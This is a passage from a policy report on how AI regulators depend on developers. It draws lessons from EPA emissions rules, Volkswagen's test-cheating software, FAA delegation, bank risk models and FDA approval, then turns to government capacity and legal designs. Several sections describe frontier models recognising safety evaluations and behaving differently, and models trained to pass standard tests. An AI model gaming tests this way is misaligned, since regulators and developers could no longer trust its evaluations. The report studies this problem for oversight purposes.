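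emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

The EPA calculated a hydrocarbon factor of 0.80 for Ford's cars, which meant the cars would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the question, used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons a mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles under the EPA's factor, below the limit of 0.41, but 0.75 grams under the Academy's. Ruckelshaus refused the suspension.

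Four of the companies went to court. Judge Leventhal (1973) sent the decision back to the EPA in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*. The only real measurements came from the companies and showed that the cars failed. To override them with a prediction, the EPA had to show that its method was reliable, and it hadn't explained why Ford's cars would improve. Leventhal also reasoned that a needless one-year delay would do modest harm to the air, while wrongly refusing one could badly damage an industry on which about one in seven American jobs depended. He wrote that the EPA could in theory shut the industry down, but that everyone knew it never would.

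He also worried about Ford, which seemed to be ahead of General Motors. If the EPA held firm and then relaxed the limit at the last minute because General Motors had failed to meet it, Ford would have spent money on cleaner cars that drove worse. A developer that delays a model to finish its safeguards runs a similar risk if its rivals are counting on a late waiver.

In April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the suspension but set interim limits, which the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) reproduces. He set the limits for California low enough to require catalysts on all new passenger cars there. Californians bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, and Ford and General Motors had said they could manage a limited start.

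| Car or limit | Hydrocarbons (grams per mile) | Carbon monoxide (grams per mile) |
|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| Federal limit, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 |
| Interim limit for 1975, most states | 1.5 | 15 |
| Interim limit for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Limit under the 1970 Act | 0.41 | 3.4 |

Almost all carmakers introduced catalysts on their 1975 models. Further postponements delayed the full limits to 1978, and in 1977 Congress delayed them again, to 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide. New cars first met the amended standards in 1981, according to the EPA's *Milestones In Auto Emissions Control*. The Act had also called for a nitrogen oxide limit of about 0.4 grams a mile by 1976. The limit was still 1.0 gram in 1981, according to the EPA's *The History of Reducing Tailpipe Emissions* (1999), and did not reach 0.4 until 1994.

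The companies may have been right that they couldn't equip every 1975 car in time, but they were wrong about the economy. Their later requests for more time deserved some suspicion, because some Californian models already met the stricter limits Congress was considering in 1977, according to a fact sheet in that year's Congressional Record.

Congress got most of what it wanted without the carmakers' agreement, partly because the EPA could question other companies too. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the agency's hearings and assessments between 1972 and 1975 produced knowledge for the regulator, suppliers and consumer advocates. Catalyst makers had a strong incentive to say the limits were achievable, because they would sell the catalysts. An AI regulator could similarly question companies that sell security tools or safety tests, but it would need a way to check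 their claims, as the EPA could by measuring tailpipe emissions.

### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that used signals such as steering and speed to recognise the official emissions test. The cars ran their full emission controls during the test and reduced them on the road, so the EPA's laboratory measurements understated their emissions in normal driving.

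Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy when they used portable instruments to test three diesel cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. Their results, published in 2014, showed that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road and the other emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed laboratory tests. The third car, a BMW, was generally within the limit on the road, so road driving alone couldn't explain the gap.

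After outsiders found excess emissions from Volkswagen's diesels, the company blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator kept testing and still found excess emissions. The Californian and federal regulators got Volkswagen to admit the deception in September 2015 by making clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesels for sale without an explanation. The EPA counted about 482,000 affected cars in the United States.

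AI models that recognise tests closely resemble Volkswagen's software, but they are harder to investigate. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose, so documents and witnesses could prove it. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it. Checking an AI model's ordinary behaviour also requires the developer's logs, whereas the researchers in West Virginia needed only some cars and a public road.

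### Aircraft and the people who check them

The FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees since the 1920s. The sociologist John Downer uses bird-strike tests to explain why. To certify an engine, testers fire birds into it from a cannon at 200 knots. The Air Line Pilots Association has questioned the speed, because aircraft often hit birds when flying faster. The FAA replied that a faster bird can put less stress on the blade. Settling even this dispute, over one condition of one engine test, requires detailed knowledge of how that engine's blades bend and break.

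*Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) argues that even unlimited money wouldn't give FAA officials the engineers' knowledge, because it comes from building engines. The agency therefore appoints experienced engineers at the manufacturers to check designs and tests on its behalf. There were about 3 of these representatives for every FAA certification employee in 1980 and 11 by 1992. In 1993 congressional auditors estimated that the FAA delegated 90 to 95% of certification work.

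Downer describes the FAA's approach as "second-order regulation", in which it mostly judges a manufacturer's engineers and judges the aircraft only indirectly. Its staff learn which engineers are careful and honest, partly from gossip, and trust the technical claims of those they respect. This works best if the manufacturer also wants a safe product, and aircraft makers usually do. After a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled options to buy the DC-10, and its maker never fully recovered. But Downer doubts that companies which stake their future on a new aircraft can keep commercial pressure from affecting how they judge risk.

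The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Boeing had been in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus. It added a system called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, and designed it to act on a reading from a single sensor. In October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed the following March, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). A faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS on both flights. Regulators then grounded the aircraft worldwide, and the FAA didn't let it fly again until November 2020.

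The Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) blamed both Boeing and the FAA. In their preliminary report, quoted by Good Morning America, they had found that Boeing failed to classify MCAS as critical to safety and played down its novelty "to avoid greater FAA scrutiny" and extra pilot training. In one Boeing simulator test, a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation, although the safety analysis assumed about four. The staff found several cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA didn't pass on relevant safety information. They also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's experts to suit Boeing, so more expertise alone wouldn't have been enough.

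Other official inquiries were less critical of delegation. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective overall. An international panel of aviation authorities focused more on gaps in the FAA's knowledge and found that FAA staff did not adequately understand how MCAS worked.

The 737 MAX doesn't refute Downer's argument, but it shows that regulators who rely on judging people need a say in who those people are and chances to talk to them. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, a unit inside the company selected and managed the employees who represented the FAA, so officials had less of both. In theory, delegation works when the delegate's bias is small, but these representatives' careers depended on a company that was behind its competitor.

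Congress kept delegation when it reformed aircraft certification in December 2020, but tightened the rules. The FAA must now approve the individuals who act for it. Manufacturers can't stop them from talking to the agency, and managers can't interfere with their work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS, and the FAA can't delegate certain critical findings until it has checked the underlying assumptions about how pilots will react.

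In January 2024 a panel came off a 737 MAX in flight, this time because of a manufacturing fault, and the FAA limited Boeing's production. The agency had issued the final safety certificate for each new MAX itself since 2019, but in September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again. Even after two crashes and a reform, the FAA evidently didn't want to do all of this work itself permanently.

AI regulators could borrow from the reform if they ever rely on company staff to check models. They would need to approve those staff, speak to them without a manager present, and protect them from reprisals. Frontier AI is a small field, and testing institutes that recruit from the companies probably know a good deal about which staff are careful. That knowledge will go out of date if nobody at the institute has worked at a company in the past several years.

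### Banks that measured their own risk

Banks have to fund part of each loan with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. More capital makes a bank safer, but it also lowers shareholders' returns, so they usually prefer less. Until the 2000s, international rules set the requirement by broad category of loan. For example, a €100 million loan to an ordinary company required €8 million of capital.

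The Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors agree on common standards, published more flexible rules in 2004 after long consultation with the banks. A bank with an approved model could estimate each borrower's chance of default and enter the result in the Committee's formula. Supervisors reviewed the models but couldn't easily judge thousands of estimates about companies the bank knew far better.

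The formula shows what a bank could gain on a loan to a large company, assuming the bank would lose 45% of the amount owed if the company defaulted and the loan has an average of two and a half years left to run.

| Bank's estimate of the yearly chance of default | Capital required for a €100 million loan |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | €5.6 million |
| 1.0% | €7.4 million |
| 1.5% | €8.4 million |

A bank that reports 0.5% when the truth is 1.5% holds a third less capital than it should.

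*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) used data on individual loans in Germany to test whether banks underestimated risk when their own estimates determined how much capital they had to hold. German banks moved their loans to this new approach at different times, so the researchers could compare loans under the old and new approaches in the same period. Banks underestimated the probability of default for loans under the new approach by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. These loans had lower capital requirements than loans under the old approach, but they defaulted more often and lost more money.

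The 2008 financial crisis doesn't seem to explain why the estimates were too low. Banks had built their models on data from better years, so the crisis could have made even honest estimates look too low. But it should also have affected estimates for loans under the traditional approach, where the estimates didn't change the capital requirement. *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, a related paper on the same reform, reports no such error for those loans. A later version of *The limits of model-based regulation* reports that banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they had understated to the regulator, so their loan officers apparently knew more about the risk than the regulatory models showed. The data can't prove that anyone lied, since people can also build a favourable model by making many small choices that each seem reasonable.

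Behn and colleagues found that large banks gained most. Their capital charges fell, and they expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that hadn't adopted models. The researchers concluded that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability.

The Basel Committee kept the models but in 2017 added a floor that keeps a bank's total capital requirement at or above 72.5% of what the standard rules would require. The floor affects only extreme cases. If a bank held only loans like the one above and reported a risk of 0.5% for each, the floor would raise its capital from €5.6 million to €5.8 million per loan. That is still far below the €8.4 million required for a true risk of 1.5%.

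An AI developer that writes its own safety plan, runs its own tests and reports the scores has a similar incentive. The German study suggests two checks. A regulator can compare the estimates that affect a company's obligations with estimates of the same kind that don't. It can also look at how the company behaves when its own money or security is at stake. For example, if a developer reports that a model is unlikely to attack other systems but keeps the model off its own most valuable servers, the regulator should ask why.

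### Medicines and the power to say no

For most new drugs, the FDA relies on evidence from the company seeking approval, which designs the trials, pays for them and collects the results. The agency can still refuse to let the company sell the drug, so the company has to produce evidence good enough to persuade a sceptical reviewer.

In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. If the FDA didn't object within a fixed period, the company could start selling the drug. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly sent back an application for the sedative thalidomide because she found the evidence inadequate. She was still asking for more evidence when doctors in Europe linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress also required companies to prove that their drugs worked, and gave the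 FDA more control over trials.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter distinguishes three kinds of FDA power. Directive power lets the agency order companies to act. Gatekeeping power comes from its veto over new drugs. Conceptual power is influence over the ideas and methods a field uses, such as what counts as a proper trial. Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive that companies sometimes abandon a promising drug midway through testing because they expect the FDA to reject it, and that the press rarely reports this. A count of formal refusals would therefore understate the agency's influence.

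In *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter argues that the FDA's authority rests mainly on a reputation for competence and vigilance. *Drug Kingpin*, in Issues in Science and Technology, summarises the parts of that reputation as whether the agency gets decisions right, has the necessary skills, follows fair procedures and acts morally. The FDA's veto over new drugs helped to build this reputation. Companies had to send the FDA their data on every new drug, so its reviewers saw failures as well as successes across the industry and could compare one company's evidence with another's.

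The difference between what reviewers and outsiders see can be large. In 2008 Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and colleagues compared the agency's files on 74 antidepressant trials with articles published in medical journals. The FDA had judged 51% of the trials positive, but anyone who read only the articles would have thought 94% were.

The FDA's power to refuse approval gives it much less leverage once a drug is on sale. Merck's painkiller Vioxx had been available for about a year when a large trial suggested that it raised the risk of heart attacks. The FDA couldn't order a new warning at the time, so it negotiated with Merck for more than a year over the wording. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, and in 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order such changes.

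Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster. The fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs, and critics object that the industry is paying for much of its own supervision. A company pays the application fee, which is more than $4 million for a drug with new clinical data, even if the FDA rejects the drug, so the agency doesn't earn more by approving it. The FDA's negotiations with the industry are a more serious problem, because they set the agency's performance targets before Congress renews the programme every five years.

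These targets include deadlines, which may affect decisions more than the money does. Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, a government could probably fund an AI regulator through developer fees without making the regulator much less independent, as long as developers had no part in setting its deadlines.

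The FDA's reputation also depends on keeping its experts. A former employee of its drug centre wrote in Asterisk that more colleagues had recently left than they could count. New staff would have the same legal veto, but they would need years to gain the experience that made companies respect it.

Some proposals would give governments a similar veto over AI models. The FDA had two advantages that an AI regulator wouldn't automatically have. Companies could wait years for a decision because patents protected their drugs from copying, and doctors already accepted controlled trials as a fair way to settle disputes. A regulator that blocked an AI model without an accepted test would probably spend much of its time defending the decision in court, as the EPA did in 1973.

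### Where the comparisons break down

Carmakers and the EPA disagreed about how far emissions could be cut, but both could measure carbon monoxide. Bank supervisors could also measure outcomes, by waiting and counting defaults. If a bank forecasts a 1% default rate for 10,000 similar loans, it expects 100 defaults in a year. A true rate of 1.5% would produce about 150, too many to put down to bad luck in a normal year.

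A forecast about catastrophes is much harder to check. Suppose a developer claims that its models have a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, but the real chance is one in 100. The probability of no disaster in ten years is 99% at the claimed rate and 90% at the real one, so a decade without a disaster would be almost no evidence for the developer's figure. Regulators can count smaller incidents instead, but nobody knows how well these predict major ones.

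Downer (2016) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that experts can know how reliable jetliners are, but not nuclear reactors, because airlines have flown similar aircraft for many millions of hours and engineers have studied the crashes and corrected the designs. He thinks the slow pace of change is a large part of why aviation is safe. Boeing, for example, announced the 737 MAX in 2011, more than five years before the FAA certified it, and much of the design came from earlier 737s. By that standard, frontier models look more like reactors, because developers replace them before anyone has much experience with them. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1 in about five months, half the FDA's usual ten-month target for reviewing a new drug.

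Developers can also alter a model or its filters overnight after approval, whereas a 1975 car kept its catalytic converter until somebody replaced it. This makes mistakes easier to fix, but test results may not apply to the current version.

The German study could make a clean comparison because many banks had made many loans, some under each system. Researchers will rarely find such a clean comparison among five to ten frontier AI developers. The frontier AI market is more like the market for large airliners, which Boeing and Airbus dominate. A regulator can get to know so few companies well, but it may also hesitate to punish one that the country needs, as Leventhal said of Detroit in 1973.

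Competition can help a regulator even in a small industry. Two Japanese carmakers, Honda and Toyo Kogyo, planned to sell 1975 cars that met low emission limits with unusual engines and no catalysts, according to the Senate Committee on Public Works. Their plans made it harder for the rest of the industry to argue that the limits were impossible to meet. Similarly, an AI company that shows a safeguard works at a reasonable cost could make it harder for its rivals to argue that they can't adopt it.

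By 1972 the EPA had a standard procedure for driving a car on rollers and analysing its exhaust. Drug reviewers had decades of experience with controlled trials. AI has no equally settled tests, and different testers can get different results from the same model by giving it different tools or more time. A standard test would make companies easier to compare, but they could train their models to pass it, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to pass the official driving cycle. A regulator would therefore need to keep some of its tests secret.

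## What limits a government's own capacity to write and carry out AI rules?

A regulator that keeps some of its tests secret needs people who can write them and replace them as models improve. It also needs staff to read safety plans, follow up on incident reports and defend decisions in court. Without such people, rules can fail even when every developer cooperates, just as governments have often struggled to carry out plans that nobody opposed.

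### Seventy agreements

In the 1960s the US Economic Development Administration funded building work in Oakland, California, to create permanent jobs for people from minorities. *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) recounts that the money was for an aircraft hangar and a terminal, and that the company leasing the terminal was supposed to expand and hire. The funds were available, local leaders seemed to be in favour and there was little conflict, but several years later almost nothing had happened.

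The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made the case famous in *Implementation* (1973). They blamed everyday causes, mainly that many people had to approve the steps and then keep their agreements. They counted 70 agreements and assumed that the success of each was independent of the others. If each has a 99% chance of succeeding, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99^70, or about 49%.

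| Chance of each agreement | Chance that all 70 succeed | Number of agreements at which failure becomes more likely than success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | 69 |
| 95% | 2.8% | 14 |
| 90% | 0.06% | 7 |
| 80% | About 1 in 6 million | 4 |

This calculation holds only if one decision has no effect on the next and a refusal is final. In practice, officials can ask again, offer something in return, or settle several points in one deal. If each attempt at an agreement has an 80% chance of success and officials can try three times, the chance of getting each agreement rises to 99.2%, and the chance of getting all 70 rises from 1 in 6 million to 57%.

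*Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) also found no empirical basis for the probabilities and concluded that the model fits only one special case. The general idea that a longer chain makes failure more likely remains popular with policymakers. But *The Thesis of Incongruent Implementation* (Hupe, 2011) reports that researchers have hardly investigated it since the early 1980s.

The assumption that agreements are independent is especially poor for frontier AI, because officials need most of their agreements from the same few companies. A developer will probably agree to most requests or resist most of them, depending on whether it wants to cooperate. If a single decision by the company settled all 70 points, the chance of success would equal the chance that the company decided to cooperate. Officials may therefore gain more from a good general arrangement with each developer than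 from removing a few steps from the procedure.

Asking again also takes time. If officials need ten agreements, one after another, and each attempt takes two weeks and succeeds 80% of the time, they will need 25 weeks on average. At the pace of Anthropic's Mythos releases, the company could easily have replaced a model by the time officials had permission to test it.

The British writer Lewis Gunn listed ten conditions for perfect implementation, which Hawker reproduces in *Policy implementation*, a textbook chapter. They include enough time and money, a valid theory of cause and effect, minimal dependence on other bodies, and perfect obedience. Gunn didn't expect any government to meet them all, and he thought meeting some of them might restrict freedom too much. A frontier AI rule based on training compute relies on an uncertain theory of what makes a model dangerous and depends heavily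 on other bodies, so governments should expect to revise it.

### Mandates that needed no developer

Looking at AI rules that governments imposed on themselves is one way to separate weak capacity from dependence on companies. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, checked how well US agencies had carried out two executive orders and an act of Congress. Many of the duties were simple, such as publishing a list of the agency's uses of AI.

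In late 2022 the researchers could verify the implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 requirements. About 88% of the agencies that probably had to publish an AI plan had not done so. Roughly half or more had not published a list of their AI uses, including some agencies that clearly used machine learning. The researchers relied on public documents, so they may have missed work agencies did privately, though this matters less for the plans and lists, which agencies were supposed to publish.

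Lawrence and colleagues blame vague instructions and a lack of staff, expertise and committed leaders. The orders left it unclear which agencies had to comply, so an agency that didn't respond could have had no uses of AI, been exempt, or ignored the order. They recommend that future mandates specify how to interpret a missing response. The same advice applies to incident reports from developers, since a company that sends none may have had no incidents or may not have looked for any.

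Results were better two years later, evidently in part because of pressure from the White House. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) reports that 86% of large agencies had published a plan, or a statement that they didn't use AI, under a newer mandate. The comparable figure for the earlier order was 12%, although that group wasn't limited to large agencies.

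However, much of the new capacity was limited. Of the chief AI officers agencies had publicly named, 89% had another main job. About two-thirds of agencies hadn't requested money specifically for AI. The rest requested an average of $270,000 to run the officer's office, excluding the Defense Department, which requested $435 million. Two-thirds of the agencies that filed plans named obstacles, most often a shortage of money, skilled staff or technical infrastructure.

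The work also depended partly on an executive order that President Trump revoked three days after Stanford published the audit. A later administration can revoke such an order much faster than agencies can hire people to carry it out.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, counted 94 AI requirements with government-wide effects as of July 2025, and ten groups with a role in overseeing them or giving advice. In April 2026 GAO recommended that four agencies, including the Defense Department, systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases, and all four agreed. These agencies can learn about models as customers, without any new legal power, but other departments can make little use of that knowledge if nobody writes it down.

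### The EU's late standards

In Europe, a lack of capacity helped delay duties that legislators had already passed. The AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, separately from general-purpose models. It sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy and human oversight, and leaves the detail to technical standards from two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Regulators presume that a company complies if it follows the finished standards, but until those exist, companies have to guess what an inspector will accept.

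The Commission originally asked for the standards by April 2025, but the work repeatedly ran late, as Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. National governments were also behind. By early 2025, only 3 of the 27 member states had named both required authorities, and 14 missed the deadline without naming any.

In July 2026 an amending law postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for some systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for others. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates. Companies had also lobbied for a delay, so the late standards weren't the only cause. But the lobbyists had a good argument because the standards were late, and it's hard to defend fining a company for not meeting standards that don't exist yet.

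The duties on frontier models avoided this delay, partly because independent experts wrote the Code of Practice in less than a year. The standards committees rely much more on engineers whose employers can spare them for years of meetings, and many of those employers sell AI. Rost adds that the committees turn ideas such as fairness into specifications but lack the democratic authority of the legislators who passed the Act. Developers therefore get another chance to influence a rule when the government lacks the staff to write its details.

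Other parts of the EU's system are still being set up. According to Uuk, the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, did not adopt its rules of procedure until its second meeting, on 16 November 2026. By then the AI Office had held its new powers over model providers for more than three months.

### Staff, budgets and pay

The government bodies responsible for frontier AI are small. The EU AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people, and the UK's AI Security Institute has about 100 technical staff. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. California gave much of its frontier AI work to existing bodies, including the Office of Emergency Services, which also prepares for earthquakes and wildfires.

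OpenAI's search of its old logs, at more than $500,000 a day, would use up CAISI's 2024 allowance in 20 days and UK AISI's £100 million of public money in about nine months. But testing a model costs far less than training one, so governments don't need to match developers' total budgets.

Pay is another obstacle. The maximum salary on the main US federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025, while frontier developers advertised base salaries above $300,000 for research engineers, plus shares. UK AISI offered up to £145,000 that year by adding a technical allowance to ordinary civil service pay, which is generous for the British government but still much less than the American companies pay.

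Few AI specialists enter government. Lawrence and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of new machine-learning PhDs went into industry in 2020 and less than 2% into government. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, puts the private sector's share of new AI PhDs at nearly 70% now and says that most researchers who could evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them.

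Governments have also done little to find such people. TechRadar's *As the Federal Government races to adopt AI* reports that the US government explicitly sought AI skills in fewer than 3% of its 56,000 technical job listings since 2016. People with those skills may have filled some of the other jobs anyway, but a specialist searching for AI work wouldn't have found those listings easily.

### Close to industry, but not run by it

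An agency that manages to recruit from developers gains their knowledge but may also adopt their outlook. In *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), the sociologist Peter Evans studied how some states worked closely with companies without serving them, comparing the efforts of Brazil, India and South Korea to build computer industries in the 1970s and 1980s.

South Korea came closest to the arrangement Evans thought worked best, which he called "embedded autonomy". Its ministries recruited on merit and rewarded long careers, so officials were committed to the organisation's goals and could resist pressure from individual companies. Officials also had regular channels for negotiating with those companies, so they knew what industry could do. Evans argued that officials need both, because without contacts in industry they lack information and can't rely on companies to carry out policy, and without a strong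 organisation behind them they can't look beyond the interests of particular companies.

By this standard, the frontier AI institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, have contacts in industry but are not yet strong organisations, and neither can credibly promise a new recruit a 20-year career. Hatheway reports that CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government, but also cites industry sources who said the administration had sidelined it. UK AISI has no founding statute, and Rost notes that its mandate changed twice in 15 months.

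Evans's cases are only a partial guide because he studied states that were promoting an industry. Korean officials could offer companies subsidies and protection from foreign competitors. A safety regulator has less to offer, although classified information about threats and a government's endorsement have some value to companies. Evans also found that Brazil and India used up political support and scarce administrative capacity on restrictive rules. Safety regulation consists largely of such rules, so combining it with close cooperation may be harder than his Korean example suggests.

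In his account, success also weakened officials' influence over local computer companies. As the companies grew, they found foreign partners and needed the state less. Frontier developers are already large, international and well funded, and a new regulator starts with little that they need.

Evans also noted that the Korean arrangement excluded everyone except industry. He suggested that ties to several social groups might last better, citing Austria and the Indian state of Kerala. The EU's Advisory Forum follows a similar idea. One of its new co-chairs comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a campaign group, and the other from a Portuguese AI company. The forum can only advise, but it gives officials regular contacts outside the large developers.

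### Where staff go next

Experts on frontier AI policy change jobs often. The Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law lists 18 writers and advisers, and six of them, including Ziosi, had changed jobs by the time it came out in November 2026, according to its author notes. One each went to Anthropic, OpenAI, California's Office of Emergency Services and the Ada Lovelace Institute (a research body), and two went to Coefficient Giving (a philanthropic funder).

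Eighteen people are too few to estimate a turnover rate, and most of them were researchers rather than officials. The list does show that companies, agencies and funders draw directly on the same small group. Some of this movement helps governments. The Office of Emergency Services, for example, gained someone who had studied how to implement the law it now has to apply.

Staff departures can do harm, particularly to a testing institute, because an evaluator who joins a developer may know the questions in the government's secret tests and which weaknesses its methods tend to miss. The government can require a waiting period before such a move, but some specialists would then refuse the government job.

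High turnover also wastes much of what an agency spends on hiring. If an institute has 100 technical staff who stay for two years on average and take six months to learn the job fully, it must replace 50 people a year, and a quarter of its staff time goes on learning. If they stayed for four years, only an eighth would. The institute would gain as much useful work as it would from hiring about 17 more people at the old turnover rate, so a career ladder might be a better use of money than a recruitment campaign.

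### What hiring can't fix

Many proposals for better AI regulation start by calling for more technical staff. Reuel and colleagues argue that governments need expertise to choose priorities, turn them into specific rules and enforce the result, and that badly designed rules could burden research and favour large companies. But they also identify requirements for which the technical methods don't yet exist, so even highly qualified officials would have none to apply. Chinese rules, for example, require providers to stop their systems from spreading "negative information", but nobody knows how to guarantee a language model's output.

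Rost goes further, arguing that some obstacles to oversight would remain even if an expert regulator had full access to a model. The first two columns below follow his categories, and the third covers how far hiring would help.

| Why officials can't see what they need | Example | Would more experts help? |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps it secret | Software that predicts reoffending for American judges | Not without a right to see it |
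| There is too much to review | More than 1,250 AI medical devices that the FDA has authorised | Yes |
| Committees turn broad legal aims into technical standards | The AI Act's high-risk rules | Partly, if they join the committees |
| Nobody can measure it reliably | Proof that a model lacks a dangerous ability | Only if they develop new methods |
| The model recognises tests and changes its behaviour | Evaluations of frontier models | Partly |
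| The company sets, runs and judges its own tests | Voluntary safety commitments | Not without authority over the company |

Hiring can fully solve only the problem of volume. Governments mainly need legal powers to address secrecy and self-assessment, and they need research to address the measurement problems.

Rost's strongest example is a model that can tell when it is being tested. He cites research in which frontier models detected safety evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy. Unlike an ordinary information gap, which closes once the company hands over the facts, this one may grow as models improve, even if the company hides nothing.

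The evidence for that conclusion is limited. Rost rated the six governance arrangements by himself, and he acknowledges that the most capable systems in his sample also had some of the weakest institutions, so he can't separate the effects of capability from those of weak institutions. At a detection rate of 80%, models still miss some tests, and skilled evaluators can learn from those to design tests that are harder to recognise.

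A government that hired staff as skilled as the developer's would no longer have to rely on the company to interpret test results, though neither side could be sure what the results mean. This would make the government more independent, but it wouldn't make the model any safer.

A regulator's ability to take a product off the market depends more on its legal power than on how many experts it has. Rost rates the FDA's ability to correct products as strong and UK AISI's as failing, because the FDA can order recalls and UK AISI has no power to order anything.

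Expertise matters more when a regulator has to decide whether a product can return, as when CAISI tested Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5. An agency without expert staff will struggle to set conditions for lifting a ban, and may keep useful products banned or accept the developer's assurance that it has fixed the problem.

### What smaller states could share

Most countries could never build a testing institute as large as Britain's on their own, but they could share one. Suppose a good evaluation team costs €20 million a year. Ten small countries could fund it for €2 million each, and developers would deal with one group of testers instead of ten. The countries would also have more bargaining power, since a company that refused access would offend all ten governments.

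When a single shared team misses a dangerous ability, though, all ten governments miss it. If one team would miss it 20% of the time, two teams that made their mistakes independently would both miss it only 4% of the time, at a cost of €4 million per country. Real teams would make some of the same mistakes, especially if they used the same software, so the benefit would be smaller. Even so, two or three competing teams would probably serve the group better than one.

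Hatheway similarly proposes a network of institutes at universities and nonprofits that would test models before and after release and publish the results. Governments and philanthropists would pay for the institutes' own computing resources. This matters because even METR, which gets early access to models from companies, uses computing credits from the developers whose models it tests.

Governments set up an international network of AI safety institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to coordinate their testing. According to Rost, the network has weakened since the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments. UK AISI still publishes its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. A small country can use it to run the same tests as Britain on an open-weight model, but the software doesn't give it access to a closed one.

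Small states can also read what larger ones publish, such as UK AISI's assessment of Mythos. Sharing confidential findings would help more, but each additional recipient would increase the risk of a leak, and a developer could reasonably object to sending details of an unfixed security flaw to dozens of governments.

The EU is the most developed example of pooling, because its AI Office can order access on behalf of 27 countries. The Future Society and two other groups sent an open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises. They were joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They point out that the most demanding duties still depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results, and they want it to support an international Technology Stability Board that Canada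 has proposed.

Countries would still have to do some of the work themselves. A joint team could establish that a model can break into government websites, but it wouldn't know which Australian portals were poorly protected or who was responsible for them. It also couldn't have checked the inbox that received OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach.

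## Which legal designs reduce the dependence, and what do they still need from developers?

A law can help a regulator with few experts by leaving it less of the work. The law can make developers prove that a model is safe, offer them a ready-made way to comply, or make them publish safety plans and follow them. It can also assign the checking to private auditors or to outside evaluators who work inside the company. All of these designs still use evidence that originates with the developer.

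### No release until the developer proves safety

In most countries a developer may release a model unless a regulator finds a reason to stop it, so a company with worrying test results gains nothing by handing them over. A law could instead ban release until the developer has shown that the model is acceptably safe, as medicines law does for drugs.

The reasoning comes from contract law. The law and economics scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in 1989 that courts should sometimes fill a gap in a contract with a term that at least one side would dislike. They called this a "penalty default", because the side that knows more has to speak up to escape it. One of their examples is Hadley v Baxendale, an English case from 1854. A carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft for copying, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for lost profits it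 couldn't have foreseen. Under that rule, a miller with an unusual amount at stake has a reason to say so in advance.

For a frontier model, the default that developers would want to avoid is a ban on release until the model is approved. Suppose a release is worth $300 million to the developer, and preparing convincing evidence costs $20 million. If the company may release the model anyway, it saves $20 million by not preparing the evidence. Under a ban, it should apply for approval whenever it thinks its chance of success is better than one in 15.

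That is a low bar, so companies will submit dangerous models as well as safe ones, and the regulator has to tell them apart. Suppose that companies submit 100 models, of which 90 are safe enough and 10 are dangerous. If a reviewer approves 81 of the safe models and 2 of the dangerous ones, 2.4% of the approved models are dangerous. If a weaker reviewer approves 6 of the dangerous ones instead of 2, the share rises to 6.9%. With no real review, it would be 10%, the same as with no ban.

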